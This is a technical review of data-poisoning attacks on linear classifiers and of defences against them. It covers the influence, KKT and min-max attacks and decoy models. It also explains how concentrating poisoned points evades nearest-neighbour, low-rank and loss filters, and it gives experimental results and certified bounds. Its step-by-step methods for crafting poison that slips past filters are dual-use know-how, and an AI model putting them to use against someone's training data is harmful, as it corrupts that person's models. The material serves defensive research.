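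The proof starts from the condition for a minimum. The trained model θ̂ satisfies

λθ̂ + (sum of clean gradients) + (sum of poison gradients) = 0.

The penalty makes the training loss strictly convex, so only one model can satisfy this condition. The poison affects the condition only through the sum of its gradients, so any other poison with the same gradient sum at θ̂ produces the same model.

The next step is to look at which gradients are available. With the hinge loss, a point whose score y⟨θ̂, x⟩ is below 1 has gradient −yx, and a point whose score is above 1 has gradient zero. (At exactly 1, any fraction of −yx counts as a gradient.) For the positive class, the available gradients and all shortened versions of them form the set

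{−αx : 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, x in F₊, ⟨θ̂, x⟩ ≤ 1},

where F₊ contains the feasible positive points. This set is convex if F₊ is convex, so the average of several gradients in it is also in it. A single location can therefore supply the average. The same argument gives a second convex set for the negative class, and one location from each set is enough.

For example, suppose θ̂ = (0.5, 0.1) and the attacker has added three positive points at (−1, 2), (0, −2) and (4, 0). Their scores are −0.3, −0.2 and 2. The third point has zero gradient, so the attacker can drop it. The midpoint of the other two, (−0.5, 0), is feasible because F₊ is convex, and its score of −0.25 is below 1. Two copies of the midpoint have the same total gradient as the two original points, (1, 0), so the attacker can use them in place of all three points.

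Logistic regression needs more care because a point's gradient shrinks gradually as its score rises. The gradient is −yx times a factor between 0 and 1, so the merged location is an average weighted by these factors. For example, two positive points with scores of −2 and 2 have factors of 0.88 and 0.12, which add up to 1. The merged point has a score of −1.52 and a factor of 0.82, so 1.22 copies of it give the same total gradient as the original two points.

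Koh and colleagues show that merging never requires more points for a broad family of losses, namely those of the form c(−y⟨θ, x⟩), where c is convex, increasing and twice differentiable, and c″/c′ never increases.

An attacker needs at most k(k − 1) distinct poisoned points against an SVM with k classes. The model has a weight vector for each class, and a poisoned point affects only the vectors for its own label and for the highest-scoring wrong class. Each ordered pair of label and wrong class gives one convex set of gradients, so there are k(k − 1) sets, which is 2 for two classes and 90 for ten digits.

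### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a fixed filter and discards points with zero loss because they have no gradient. However, the semidefinite attack on data-dependent filters uses such points to move the centroids. Koh and colleagues expect a refitted filter to accept the concentrated version of an attack in most cases, but they do not prove it.

The theorem also allows fractional copies of a point, such as 17.4. Rounding to whole numbers matters much less in an attack with 390 points than in one with three. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* studies an attacker who must add an exact number of points with prescribed labels, and notes that the theorem does not justify searching only two locations in that problem.

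The penalty causes a smaller mismatch. The proof adds a penalty of fixed size to the total loss, but the defender in the experiments adds it to the average loss. The two-point version may contain fewer points than the original attack, which weakens the penalty relative to the total loss by at most about 3% when ε = 3%.

The feasible set is convex under the sphere filter, the slab filter, or both, but not when word counts must be whole numbers, so attacks on text again search over documents with fractional word counts and round the result.

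### Staying inside the sphere after rounding

Koh and colleagues constrain a document's average squared distance after rounding, whereas the search in the 2017 attack used a smaller radius.

The average square of a fractional count x after random rounding is

f(x) = the highest value of (2k + 1)x − k(k + 1) over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The graph of f joins the squares of the whole numbers with straight lines. For example, f(0.1) is 0.1, while 0.1² is only 0.01. The new constraint for a centroid μ and radius r is

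Σ f(xᵢ) − 2⟨x, μ⟩ + ‖μ‖² ≤ r².

In the earlier example, the new constraint treats the document with 0.1 of each of 10,000 words as about 32 from zero, which is usually its distance after rounding. The document with 100 whole words still counts as 10 from zero, so the attacker can use it when the radius is 10.

Because f is a maximum of straight lines, an attacker can write the constraint as a linear program, an optimization problem with only linear expressions. Its solutions also tend to be close to whole numbers, so rounding changes them less. But the constraint only controls an average, so an individual document can still fall outside the sphere by chance.

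Rounding also scatters copies that started at the same location, so Koh and colleagues round fewer documents and include each result two or three times.

### How concentration defeats other detectors

Repeating a few points saves computation and helps the attack pass filters that remove isolated points. Koh and colleagues consider three such filters in addition to the sphere and slab.

A nearest-neighbour filter deletes points that are far from their closest neighbours. If it measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, an attacker can evade it by placing six copies of a point at one location, because each copy has five others at distance zero. The copies can be any distance from the clean data.

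A low-rank filter finds the few directions that explain most of the variation in the data and deletes points that lie far from the subspace they span. Suppose there are 10,000 clean points whose features have mean 0 and variance 1, so their squared coordinates along any one direction sum to about 10,000. If the attacker puts 300 points at distance 100 in a single direction, they add 3,000,000 to that direction's sum. The filter then picks it as the most important direction and doesn't flag the poisoned points. If the same points were spread across 300 perpendicular directions, each direction's sum would grow by only 10,000.

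A loss filter trains a model on all the data and deletes the points that the model fits badly. Fitting one strange point does little to reduce the total training loss, but fitting 300 identical points reduces it much more. Training is therefore more likely to fit the identical points, which lowers their loss, so the filter keeps them.

Koh and colleagues point out that the attacker can get around duplicate removal by adding a little random noise to each copy, which keeps the group tight without exact repeats.

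Concentrating the poison helps much less against the sphere and slab filters, because a small share of poison cannot move a class centroid far if the clean data are well clustered. The attacks therefore include these two filters as explicit constraints and rely partly or wholly on concentration to pass the other three.

### The influence attack

The influence attack works on the two-level problem directly, by moving the poisoned points in small steps that raise the test loss. To do this, it has to estimate how the trained model would change if a poisoned point x̃ moved slightly. Let g be the average gradient of the loss on the test data and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, both at θ̂. Up to a constant factor, the test loss changes with x̃ at the rate

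−gᵀ H⁻¹ ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x̃.

The last factor measures how moving x̃ changes the gradient of the poison point's loss with respect to the model parameters. H⁻¹ converts this into a change in the trained model, and g converts that into a change in test loss. For a point that the model gets clearly wrong, the formula gives y H⁻¹g as the direction to move x̃, which is the same for every such point with the same label.

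The attack starts from clean points with flipped labels that still pass the filter, and then repeats these steps.

1. Train the model on the clean data and the current poison.
2. Compute the direction above for each of the two distinct poisoned points.
3. Move each point a small step in its direction.
4. If a point has left the feasible set, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest feasible point.
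5. Recompute the centroids if the attack allows for a data-dependent filter.

The projection is unique because the feasible set is convex. The labels stay fixed because an attacker cannot change them in small steps. Koh and colleagues set each label's share of the poison to the other class's share of the clean data. If 30% of the clean emails are spam, 70% of the poison is labeled spam.

Because the second derivative of the hinge loss is zero almost everywhere, the influence attack replaces the loss with a smooth version,

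δ log(1 + exp((1 − y⟨θ, x⟩)/δ)),

which approaches the hinge loss as δ shrinks. The attacker can now compute a useful H, but the search is still local and can stop at a poor solution. Each step also requires a costly calculation with H⁻¹, which made the attack too slow for IMDB.

### Decoy parameters

The other two attacks avoid much of this difficulty by choosing the model first. The attacker picks decoy parameters θ_d, a model with high test error that the defender could plausibly learn, and then looks for poison that steers training toward that model. Once the decoy is fixed, the attacker no longer has to predict how each change to the poison will affect the model.

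The decoy must have low loss on the clean data, because the defender minimizes the clean and poison losses together. Let θ_c be the model trained on clean data alone. As before, C is the average clean loss, and P is the total poison loss divided by n. If we leave out the penalty, the defender can learn θ_d only if it does at least as well as θ_c on all the data:

C(θ_d) − C(θ_c) ≤ P(θ_c) − P(θ_d) ≤ ε × (highest feasible loss under θ_c).

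If ε = 3% and no feasible point has a loss above 10 under the clean model, the decoy's clean loss can exceed the clean model's by at most 0.3. The attacker therefore wants a decoy that misclassifies many points, each by a small margin, because a misclassified point's loss is at least 1 but need not be much higher.

Koh and colleagues find such decoys with a simple recipe. They take the test points that the clean model fits worst, flip their labels, add several copies of each to the clean data, and train a model on the mixture. Flipping these labels costs little because the clean model was already unsure about the points or wrong about them. Let m be the number of flipped copies. By comparing the decoy with the clean model on the mixture, they get

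C(θ_d) ≤ C(θ_c) + (m/n) × (average loss of θ_c on the flipped copies).

If there are a tenth as many flipped copies as clean points, with an average loss of 0.5 under θ_c, the decoy's clean loss is at most 0.05 higher. (The paper's description of the experiments selects points by their loss after flipping, which is the reverse. The argument for low clean loss needs the loss before flipping.)

Varying the number of copies and the cutoff gives a range of decoys. For Enron, the researchers generated 99 and dropped any that had both lower test error and higher training loss than another, which left 48. They ran the attack with each one and kept the most damaging result. The attack sometimes did more damage when it aimed for a decoy with high test error and fell slightly short than when it exactly reached one with lower test error.

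However, the recipe does not account for the filter, so it may produce only decoys that no feasible poison can reach. If attacks based on these decoys fail, the defender should try other decoys before trusting the filter.

### The KKT attack

The KKT attack searches for poisoned points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at the decoy parameters θ_d. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard conditions for a solution to a constrained optimization problem. Here they reduce to the equation at the start of the two-point proof, with θ_d in place of θ̂.

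Let g_c be the average clean gradient at the decoy. The attacker places a fraction ε₊ of poison at x₊ with label +1 and a fraction ε₋ at x₋ with label −1. For an SVM, the problem is

minimize ‖g_c + λθ_d − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖²

subject to 1 − ⟨θ_d, x₊⟩ ≥ 0, 1 + ⟨θ_d, x₋⟩ ≥ 0, ε₊ + ε₋ = ε, and both points in F.

If the minimum is zero, training on this poison produces the decoy exactly. (For a defender who adds the penalty to the average loss over all points, λ should strictly be multiplied by 1 + ε.)

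The first two constraints keep each point's score at or below 1 under the decoy, so that it still has a gradient there. The second is misprinted in the paper's equation (17), which has the positive point x₊ where it should have the negative point x₋. As printed, both constraints apply to the positive point, so the solver can place the negative point where its hinge loss is zero and it contributes none of the gradient that the attack assumes.

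For fixed ε₊ and ε₋, the problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best points. The attacker tries several splits between the labels and keeps the one that causes the highest test error.

In the one-dimensional example, a sphere filter can block the decoy θ_d = −0.01 if its radius is small enough. The penalty is too small to affect the arithmetic. The average clean gradient is −2, so if all the poison has the label +1, the attacker needs 0.03 × x₊ = −2, or x₊ = −66.7. A filter with radius 100 allows this point. One with radius 60 allows nothing below −58, so the attacker cannot cancel the remaining gradient of 0.26, and the trained model stays near 0.5.

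A more extreme decoy is harder to reach, even without a filter. At θ_d = −1, a positive point at −66.7 has a score of 66.7, so the model already fits it and the point contributes no gradient. The score constraint keeps x₊ at −1 or above, where the poison can cancel only 0.03 of the clean gradient.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, extend the method to other losses, including those of neural networks. Their Gradient Canceling attack uses gradient descent to move all the poisoned points so that the total gradient is as small as possible. They make most of their decoys by directly changing a trained model's weights to do as much harm as possible within a set limit.

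### The min-max attack

The min-max attack starts from the 2017 algorithm, whose poison can raise the training loss without harming predictions on clean data. A loss filter can also easily find poison that the model fits this poorly.

Koh and colleagues fix this with one extra constraint. Every poisoned point must have low loss under the decoy:

ℓ(θ_d; x, y) ≤ τ.

They set τ to 0.25. The attack searches for points that the current model fits badly and the decoy fits well, so training on them pulls the model towards the decoy. If the model reaches the decoy, the poisoned points have low loss and therefore also pass the loss filter.

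For the hinge loss, the new constraint is y⟨θ_d, x⟩ ≥ 1 − τ. The constraint is linear in x, so finding the worst point is no harder than before.

In the one-dimensional example with radius 100, the original algorithm's points at −98 and 102 balance, leaving θ at zero and the clean loss at 1. With θ_d = −0.01 and τ = 0.25, a poisoned point with a positive label must lie at −75 or below, which rules out 102. θ then ends at about −0.0102 or lower, and the model misclassifies every clean point, with a clean loss of at least 1.02.

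The extra constraint shrinks the feasible set, so the values of U(θ) computed during this attack do not bound the loss from other attacks. A defender who wants the certified bound must run the original algorithm without a decoy. Koh and colleagues leave open whether decoys could also help tighten the bound.

### Comparing the three attacks

The three attacks have different requirements, but all assume that the attacker knows the clean data and the training procedure, and that the defender's training reaches the minimum loss.

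| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Further requirements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Starting points, split between labels | A smooth loss and a feasible set that allows projection | Slow, and can stop at a local maximum |
| KKT | Decoys, splits between labels | A convex problem for the poisoned points, as with the hinge loss and a convex feasible set | Depends on the decoys, and has too many splits to try with many classes |
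| Min-max | Decoys, a limit on loss under the decoy | Test data that resemble the clean training data, and a way to find the worst feasible point | Depends on the decoys, and suits only indiscriminate attacks |

The influence and KKT attacks can target any test set, so a defender can also use them to test defenses against targeted attacks. The min-max attack uses training loss as a substitute for test loss, which makes sense only if the training and test data are similar. However, it chooses the labels automatically and does not need a convex feasible set. If the defender can run only one attack on an SVM, the KKT attack is a sensible choice because it tests each decoy quickly. But the attacks fail for different reasons, so surviving one is weak evidence that a defense would survive the others.

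### Approaching a target one point at a time

The KKT attack requires the number of poisoned points in advance and has to start again if that number changes. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) instead add points one at a time. Given a target model θ_p, which can be a decoy, they repeat two steps.

1. Train a model θ_t on the clean data and all the poison so far.
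2. Add the point (x, y) that maximizes ℓ(θ_t; x, y) − ℓ(θ_p; x, y).

This greedy rule picks the point where the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most. It resembles the min-max attack, but it subtracts the target model's loss instead of capping it, and it fully retrains the model in each round. Suya and colleagues did not test it with a filter, but a defender can add one by restricting the search in the second step to F.

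Their convergence theorem measures the gap between two models as the largest amount by which the first model's loss exceeds the second's on any allowed point. Let Δ be the smallest gap to the target among the first T models. Then

Δ ≤ [Regret(T) + n(C(θ_p) − C(θ_c)) + nλ(R(θ_p) − R(θ_c))]/(γT),

where R(θ) = ½‖θ‖² for an SVM and γ is a positive constant that depends on the target and the task. The formula in the main text of the paper leaves out the term with R, but the proof in the appendix includes it.

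The proof uses the same idea as Proposition 1 of the 2017 paper. Retraining on all the data so far is follow-the-leader, a standard online-learning method. Its total loss exceeds the target's by at most the regret. The greedy rule maximizes the excess in each round, so if the total excess is limited, the gap must be small in at least one round.

With a convex loss whose slope is bounded and a penalty like the SVM's, regret grows as log T. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as log(T)/T, although the paper's abstract gives a slower rate, 1/√T. The theorem applies only to targets that some training set could produce, and if there is a filter, every point in that training set would have to be feasible. The target's extra clean loss also appears in the numerator, which is another reason to choose decoys with low clean loss.

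Suya and colleagues tested this last point on MNIST-1-7. They changed the 2018 recipe so that it updates the model while choosing which labels to flip. For targets with about 11% test error, this reduced the average clean loss from 0.38 to 0.25. The attack then needed 2,432 points instead of 5,810 to get equally close to its target.

Given the same targets and the same number of points, the greedy attack and the KKT attack did similar damage to SVMs on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, but their effects on logistic regression differed. With 181 poisoned points on Dogfish, the greedy attack reduced the accuracy of logistic regression to 72.5%, while the KKT attack left it at 99.5%. With the logistic loss, the KKT problem is no longer convex, and the solver apparently failed to find good points. A failed KKT attack is therefore weak evidence that a logistic regression model is robust to poisoning.

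### How many points a target needs

Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of points that any attack needs to produce a given target. Take any other model θ. On the clean data, the target's total loss is higher than that of θ by n(C(θ_p) − C(θ)), and the poison has to make up this difference. Each poisoned point can contribute at most the largest feasible value of ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_p; x, y). If we leave out the penalty, the number of poisoned points is therefore at least

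n(C(θ_p) − C(θ)) / max over (x, y) in F of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_p; x, y)].

The full version adds nλ(R(θ_p) − R(θ)) to the numerator and λ(R(θ) − R(θ_p)) to the denominator. Every θ gives a valid lower bound, so the analyst can compute the bound for each model that appears during the greedy attack and keep the highest one.

In the one-dimensional example with radius 60, the target θ_p = −0.01 has a clean loss of 1.02, while θ = 0.5 has a clean loss of zero. The most useful feasible point for the attacker is at −58, where the two models' losses differ by 29.58. The attacker therefore needs at least 1.02/29.58, or 3.45%, as many poisoned points as clean ones, which explains why the KKT attack failed with 3%. A tighter filter reduces this difference in loss, so the attacker needs more points.

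On real data, again without a filter, Suya and colleagues calculated lower bounds on the number of poisoning points needed to produce the same SVMs as their own attack. One attack on a subgroup in a dataset of personal incomes used 1,866 points and the lower bound was 1,667, so no attack could have used far fewer. For a target with about 5% error on MNIST-1-7, the attack used 1,737 points and the lower bound was 874, so either a more efficient attack exists or the lower bound is too low.

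The calculation requires the exact maximum in the denominator. This is practical for the hinge loss, but for logistic regression a local search may miss the maximum and make the result too high. Lu and colleagues offer a threshold that avoids the search. If g is the average clean gradient at the target θ, an attack can produce the target only if

ε ≥ ⟨θ, g⟩/m,

where m is about 0.28 for logistic regression and 1 for the hinge loss. The number m is the most that one poisoned point can contribute against the clean data along the direction of θ, wherever the attacker puts it. Moving a point further out does not help indefinitely, because the model eventually fits it and its pull fades.

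For θ = −0.01 in the one-dimensional example, the threshold is 2%. The true requirement is 3.45% under the sphere filter with radius 60, because the threshold does not account for the filter. For θ = −1, the threshold is 200%, so no attacker with 3% poison can produce that model under any filter. The threshold also gives a minimum for the number of copies an attack needs, whereas the two-point theorem limits only the number of distinct locations.

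A defender can use either result to rule out a particular bad model at a given poison fraction, but an attacker may settle for a different bad model. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* makes a similar point about the convergence theorem. The theorem shows that the attack approaches its target as the number of points grows, but it does not identify which target would cause the most damage with a fixed number of points. To find that target, the defender still depends on the quality of the decoys.

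## What the attacks achieved against the filters

In 2018, Koh and colleagues tested their three attacks on linear SVMs defended by five filters: sphere, slab, nearest-neighbour, low-rank and loss. An attacker can evade the last three by concentrating the poison. The attacker could add at most 3% poison. The defender fitted each filter to the mixture of clean and poisoned points, deleted the worst-scoring 5% of each class, and trained on the rest.

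The defender ran one filter at a time, and the attacker had to use the same poisoned points against all five. Koh and colleagues scored each attack by the lowest test error it caused across the five filters, so an attack that got past four filters but failed against the fifth counted as a failure. They did not test the filters in combination, but the attacker designed the points to satisfy both the sphere and slab limits, so running both filters would probably not have helped much.

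Deleting 5% of each class can remove too few emails when one class is small. On Enron, the influence attack labels about 87 of its 124 poisoned emails (70%) as spam. Together with about 1,240 clean spam emails, they make a class of about 1,330, from which the filter deletes about 66. Even if the filter ranked every poisoned email in that class as more suspicious than every clean one, about 21 poisoned emails labeled as spam would remain in the training set.

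### Results on the text datasets

The table gives the test errors at 3% poison, and the time each attack needed to reach 17% error on Enron against the sphere filter.

| Attack | Enron test error | IMDB test error | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.6% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

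With 124 added emails, the min-max attack raised the spam filter's error rate from one email in 33 to almost one in four. The KKT and min-max attacks ran on two processor cores, while the influence attack also used a graphics card and was still by far the slowest. The min-max attack took 28 minutes to process its first decoy, which already produced an error of 23.0%. The KKT attack is fast enough that a defender could rerun it after every change to a threshold.

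Koh and colleagues report an error of 18.3% for the influence attack on Enron when the attacker fits the filter once, to the clean data. This is the lowest error over the five filters. For a version of the attack that refits the filter as the poison changes, they report 21% in the text and 23% in a figure caption, without explaining the difference. The 24% in the abstract is the min-max result, rounded up.

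On the full MNIST dataset, with all ten digits, the min-max attack with 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% against the sphere filter and to 13.7% against the loss filter. The other two attacks were impractical here because they would have required a search over how to divide the poison among up to 90 locations.

### Which filters stopped which attacks

All the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried failed against the filters. Flipping the labels of test emails and adding them to the Enron training data raised the error by only about 2 points, even though only the sphere filter was in use. The filters would have seemed adequate if they had been tested only against these attacks.

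Two of the older attacks became dangerous after fairly small changes. The original min-max attack, from the 2017 paper, has no decoy. Koh and colleagues added repeated points and their improved rounding method to it, but the loss filter still held the error to 10.0% on Enron. This fits what Steinhardt and colleagues saw on the image datasets, where the trained model fitted the poison almost perfectly except when ε was small. At ε = 3%, the model can leave the poison with a high loss, and a loss filter removes high-loss points. Requiring the poison to have low loss under a decoy raised the error to 23.7%.

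The influence attack depended on concentrating the poisoned points. Without the improved rounding method, it caused a few percentage points less test error on Enron. When the attacker also optimized each poisoned point separately instead of using copies of two, the points ended up far apart, and the loss and low-rank filters removed many of them. Error under those filters stayed at or below 11%. On this dataset, they caught poison that satisfied the sphere and slab limits.

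The slab filter's benefit over the sphere filter alone depends on the dataset. On MNIST-1-7, an attacker facing only the sphere filter could raise the error to 4% with 1% poison, or 130 images. With both filters, even 3% poison hardly changed the error. On Enron, adding the slab lowered the error by only a few percentage points.

If valid inputs can be arbitrarily large, an attacker facing only the slab filter could do unlimited damage. The sphere filter is therefore worth keeping even where it does little to stop a careful attack, because it prevents the much cruder attack of adding extremely large inputs.

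### Refitting the filter during the attack

The defender in these tests always computed the centroids from poisoned data, but most of the attacks treated the filter as fixed, which could have weakened them. Koh and colleagues tested this by having the influence attack recompute the filter after each round of changes to the poison. On Enron, this raised the error from 18.3% to the 21% or 23% mentioned above.

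The gain is small because 3% poison barely changes the direction of the line between the centroids, and weakening the slab would have gained little on Enron anyway.

Refitting the filter matters more when there is more poison. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST-1-7, the influence attack raised the test error by 1.1 points with the filter held fixed and by 7.5 points with refitting. Both increases are far below the 40% error that Steinhardt and colleagues reached at the same poison fraction with their semidefinite program. Koh and colleagues suggest that their own step size or starting point may have been poor, or that gradient methods may not work well with this much poison.

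Testing a filter by attacking it can underestimate the worst case. A defender who relied on the refitted influence attack would have put the worst case at about 8%, even though that attack accounts for the moving centroids.

### Regularization

An attacker normally has to guess some details of the defender's training, so Koh and colleagues used the Enron dataset to test attacks built for one kind of training against defenders who trained differently.

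In the first of these tests, the attacker assumed a regularization strength λ of 0.09, and the defender used values from 0.009 to 0.9. With the sphere filter, error generally rose with λ. This filter deletes the same points whatever model the defender trains, so the rise must come from how the model responds to the same poison.

A small example shows how a stronger penalty can hurt. Suppose half of the clean points are at (1, 0) with label +1 and the other half are at (−1, 0) with label −1. The attacker adds 3% poison at (−40, 40) with label +1, and the SVM minimizes C + P plus the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖².

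| λ | Learned θ without poison | Learned θ with poison | Clean points misclassified with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1.025) | None |
| 50 | (0.02, 0) | (−0.0025, 0.0225) | All |

With the weak penalty, the model fits the poison with the second feature and the clean points with the first. This takes a fairly long weight vector, which the strong penalty rules out. A short vector can still give the poison a score of 1, because the poison is so far from the origin, but it can't do so for the clean points. The model then minimizes its training objective by fitting the poison at the expense of the clean data. Without poison, the same strong penalty is harmless, since the short vector still classifies every clean point correctly.

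A loss filter would make things worse in this example. Under the strongly regularized model, the poison has zero loss and every clean point has a loss of slightly more than 1, so the filter would delete clean points first.

Koh and colleagues suggest that defenders might want to use less regularization. This helped against the influence attack, whose error fell below 10% at λ = 0.009, but not much against the min-max attack, which still reached 22%. They also note that Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found the opposite in image recognition, where less regularization made the model more vulnerable. Those models had no filter and few training points (500 handwritten digits, for example) relative to their number of features. A defender should probably test several values of λ on data like their own rather than follow either rule.

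### Where the loss filter recovers ground

The loss filter behaves differently because it depends on the model the defender trains. To get past it, the attacker needs poison that this model fits well. If the attacker planned for a different model, some of the poison can have a high enough loss for the filter to delete it.

On Enron, stronger regularization made the model easier to damage with any poison that survived filtering, but it sometimes also made the loss filter better at removing the poison. The min-max attack was an exception at first, and did more damage against the loss filter as λ rose above 0.09. Koh and colleagues suspect that this is because the attack caps each poisoned point's loss under the decoy at 0.25, which leaves some room for error. The KKT attack sets its limit from the spread of losses under the decoy, and the influence attack sets none.

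Two further tests gave a similar result. In one, the defender made a single pass over the training data with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example and does not reach the minimum loss. In the other, the defender used the logistic loss while the attacker had planned for the hinge loss. The loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but all three attacks stayed effective against the other four filters.

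The loss filter is therefore a sensible addition to the sphere and slab, though it requires training one extra model. However, its advantage depends on the attacker guessing wrong about how the defender trains. An attacker who learns the training method can plan for it, and one who doesn't can set a stricter limit on the poison's loss, as Koh and colleagues recommend. They did not test how much damage such a cautious attack would still do.

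### Broken filters and broken certificates

The 2018 attacks defeated filters many times, by getting poison through them that did more damage than the defender could accept. They did not invalidate any certificate. To do that, feasible poison would have to raise the training loss above the certified bound U*, which could happen only if there were a mistake in the proof or the computation.

The filters failed badly on Enron and IMDB. This did not contradict the 2017 bound, which was already too high on these datasets to be a useful guarantee. On MNIST-1-7, where the bound was below 0.1 even at ε = 0.3, the influence attack with 3% poison had no appreciable effect.

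Dogfish is a closer case. Its certified bound was also below 0.1 at ε = 0.3, and the influence attack raised the test error from 1.3% to 8% with only 3% poison. This does not contradict the bound, although the bound at 3% can't be higher than the one at 30% and may well be below 0.08. The bound was for a filter that used the true centroids, while the 2018 defender used poisoned centroids and deleted only 5% of each class. The bound also limits training loss, and test error can be noticeably higher because Dogfish has more dimensions than training points. The 2017 estimate for poisoned centroids is a fairer comparison. It was around 0.12 for ε up to 5%, and the error under the attack stayed below that.

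The attacks also did the most damage on the two datasets with high bounds, so the bound was a good guide to where they would work, although four datasets is a small sample. On the two image datasets, the low bound is better evidence of safety than the failed attack, because that attack was the influence attack, the weakest of the three on Enron.

No certificate covered the nearest-neighbour, low-rank or loss filters. Koh and colleagues leave open whether the 2017 method could include the loss filter.

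Later descriptions of this work sometimes overlook the differences between datasets. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes the 2017 paper's spherical filter and several others as "easily broken" by attacks that place poisoned points near one another or optimize them to evade detection. That is fair for Enron and IMDB but wrong for MNIST-1-7 at 3% poison. Placing points near one another also does little against a sphere filter. The 2018 attacks pass it because the attacker knows roughly where its boundary is and keeps the poisoned points inside.

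### How much a real attacker could do

The attacker in the main tests knows the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. All three attacks use the test set, and the attacker picks the influence attack's step size based on test-set results.

Koh and colleagues measured how much this knowledge is worth on Enron by giving the attacker only the clean training data.

| Attack | Test error, attacker knows the test set | Test error, attacker does not |
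|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% |

When the attacker did not know the test set, the influence attack did about half as much damage, and the min-max attack did more than three quarters as much. The filters failed on Enron even then, since an error of 19% is more than six times the clean error. An attacker with a separate validation sample would probably do somewhat better.

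It is harder to assess how much the attacks depend on knowing the clean training data. Koh and colleagues expect a similar sample to work nearly as well if the training set is large, because the attacks use the clean data mainly to compute an average gradient. That seems plausible, but they did not test it. They also gave the attacker the correct λ in the main tests. A real defender would choose λ after the poison had arrived, so the attacker would have to predict it.

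On the other hand, none of the attacks is designed to make the filter delete useful clean points, and all three rely on heuristics, so a better search might find more damaging poison within the same limits. The errors in the first table therefore don't predict what a typical attacker would achieve, and a fully informed attacker could cause larger ones.

The attacker's control over labels may be the most important assumption in practice. The attacker chooses the label of every poisoned point, and a person who read the email or review might well choose a different one. This control is realistic when users supply the labels, for example by attaching a star rating to a review or reporting an email as spam. It is much less realistic when the defender's own staff label the data, because an attacker who needs a wrong label would have to fool them as well as the filter. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes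 did not need wrong labels, because its messages really were spam.

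## Why some datasets resist poisoning and others do not

The 2018 attacks did a lot of damage on Enron and almost none on MNIST-1-7. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang suspected that high dimension, irrelevant features and poorly separated classes help the attacker. Their four datasets fit this qualitative explanation. In 2023, Suya and colleagues turned it into three quantities that a defender can compute from clean data.

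### The best possible attack

A dataset that survives every known attack may be robust, or the attacks may be poor. To separate the two cases, Suya and colleagues define an optimal attack. For a given sample of n clean points, it is the set of at most εn feasible points that gives the trained model the highest error rate on the true distribution. Computing it for a real dataset is very hard, so they also define a version that is easier to analyse. The true distribution D replaces the sample, and the attacker picks a distribution Q of feasible poison and a fraction δ of at most ε. The defender learns the θ that minimizes

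(expected loss on D) + δ × (expected loss on Q),

and the attacker again wants the highest error rate.

With enough data, the two versions give nearly the same error. Suya and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the difference is at most 2ρ√(a/b). The term a is the largest gap between any model's average loss on the sample and its expected loss. The term b measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and ρ limits how fast the error rate changes with θ. For linear models, a shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving the bound takes about sixteen times as much data.

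An attacker provably never loses by using the whole budget, provided that all the clean points are feasible. The attacker can spend any leftover budget on points in the same proportions as the existing mixture of clean data and poison, which multiplies the training loss by a constant and leaves the best θ unchanged. An attack that does less damage as ε rises is therefore not optimal, and on Enron this happens with several of the best known attacks.

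### An exact answer in one dimension

Suya and colleagues work out the optimal attack exactly for one simple case. Each input is a single number, the two classes are equally common, and both are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ. The attacker can place poison points anywhere from −u to u, with either label. The model has a weight of +1 or −1 and an unrestricted offset.

The optimal attack then needs at most two locations, −u with label +1 and u with label −1. If u is large enough, the poison reverses the sign of the weight, and the error rate becomes one minus the clean error rate. Otherwise the attacker can only shift the boundary, and does best by putting all the poison at one of the two locations.

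Suppose the class means are −2 and 2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.03. With the correct weight, the expected clean loss is 0.083 and each poisoned point has a loss of 1 + u when the attacker splits the poison evenly. With the reversed weight, the clean loss is 3.000 and the poison has no loss. The weight reverses when

0.083 + 0.03 × (1 + u) ≥ 3.000,

which means u must be at least about 96. The table applies the theorem to this case and two others, all at 3% poison.

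| Distance between means | σ | Clean error | u needed to reverse the weight | Worst error below that u | Worst error above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.3% | 96 | 2.4% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 15.9% | 88 | 16.0% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.9% | 27 | 30.9% | 69.1% |

Classes that are close together or widely spread are easier to reverse. The jump from almost no damage to total failure happens partly because the weight is fixed. When Suya and colleagues let the weight take any value in simulations, a larger u shrank it gradually. The clean scores then moved closer together, so a small shift of the boundary misclassified more points. Once u was large enough, the error rose steadily with u, and faster when the classes overlapped more.

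### Three quantities for any dataset

In higher dimensions, Suya and colleagues reduce each point to its score under θ_c, the model trained on clean data, and then compute three quantities.

- **Sep**, the separation, is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- **SD**, the spread, is the square root of the average variance of the scores within a class, weighted by class size.
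- **Size**, the projected size of the feasible set, is the highest score any feasible point can have minus the lowest.

For the hinge loss, their general upper bound on the error rate after any feasible attack is

(expected clean loss of θ_c) + ε × (1 + Size).

This is the 2017 formula U(θ) at the clean model, with a cruder estimate of the worst feasible loss. The estimate assumes that the clean model's boundary passes through the feasible set. Separation and spread affect the result through the clean loss, which is low when the gap between the classes is large compared with their spread.

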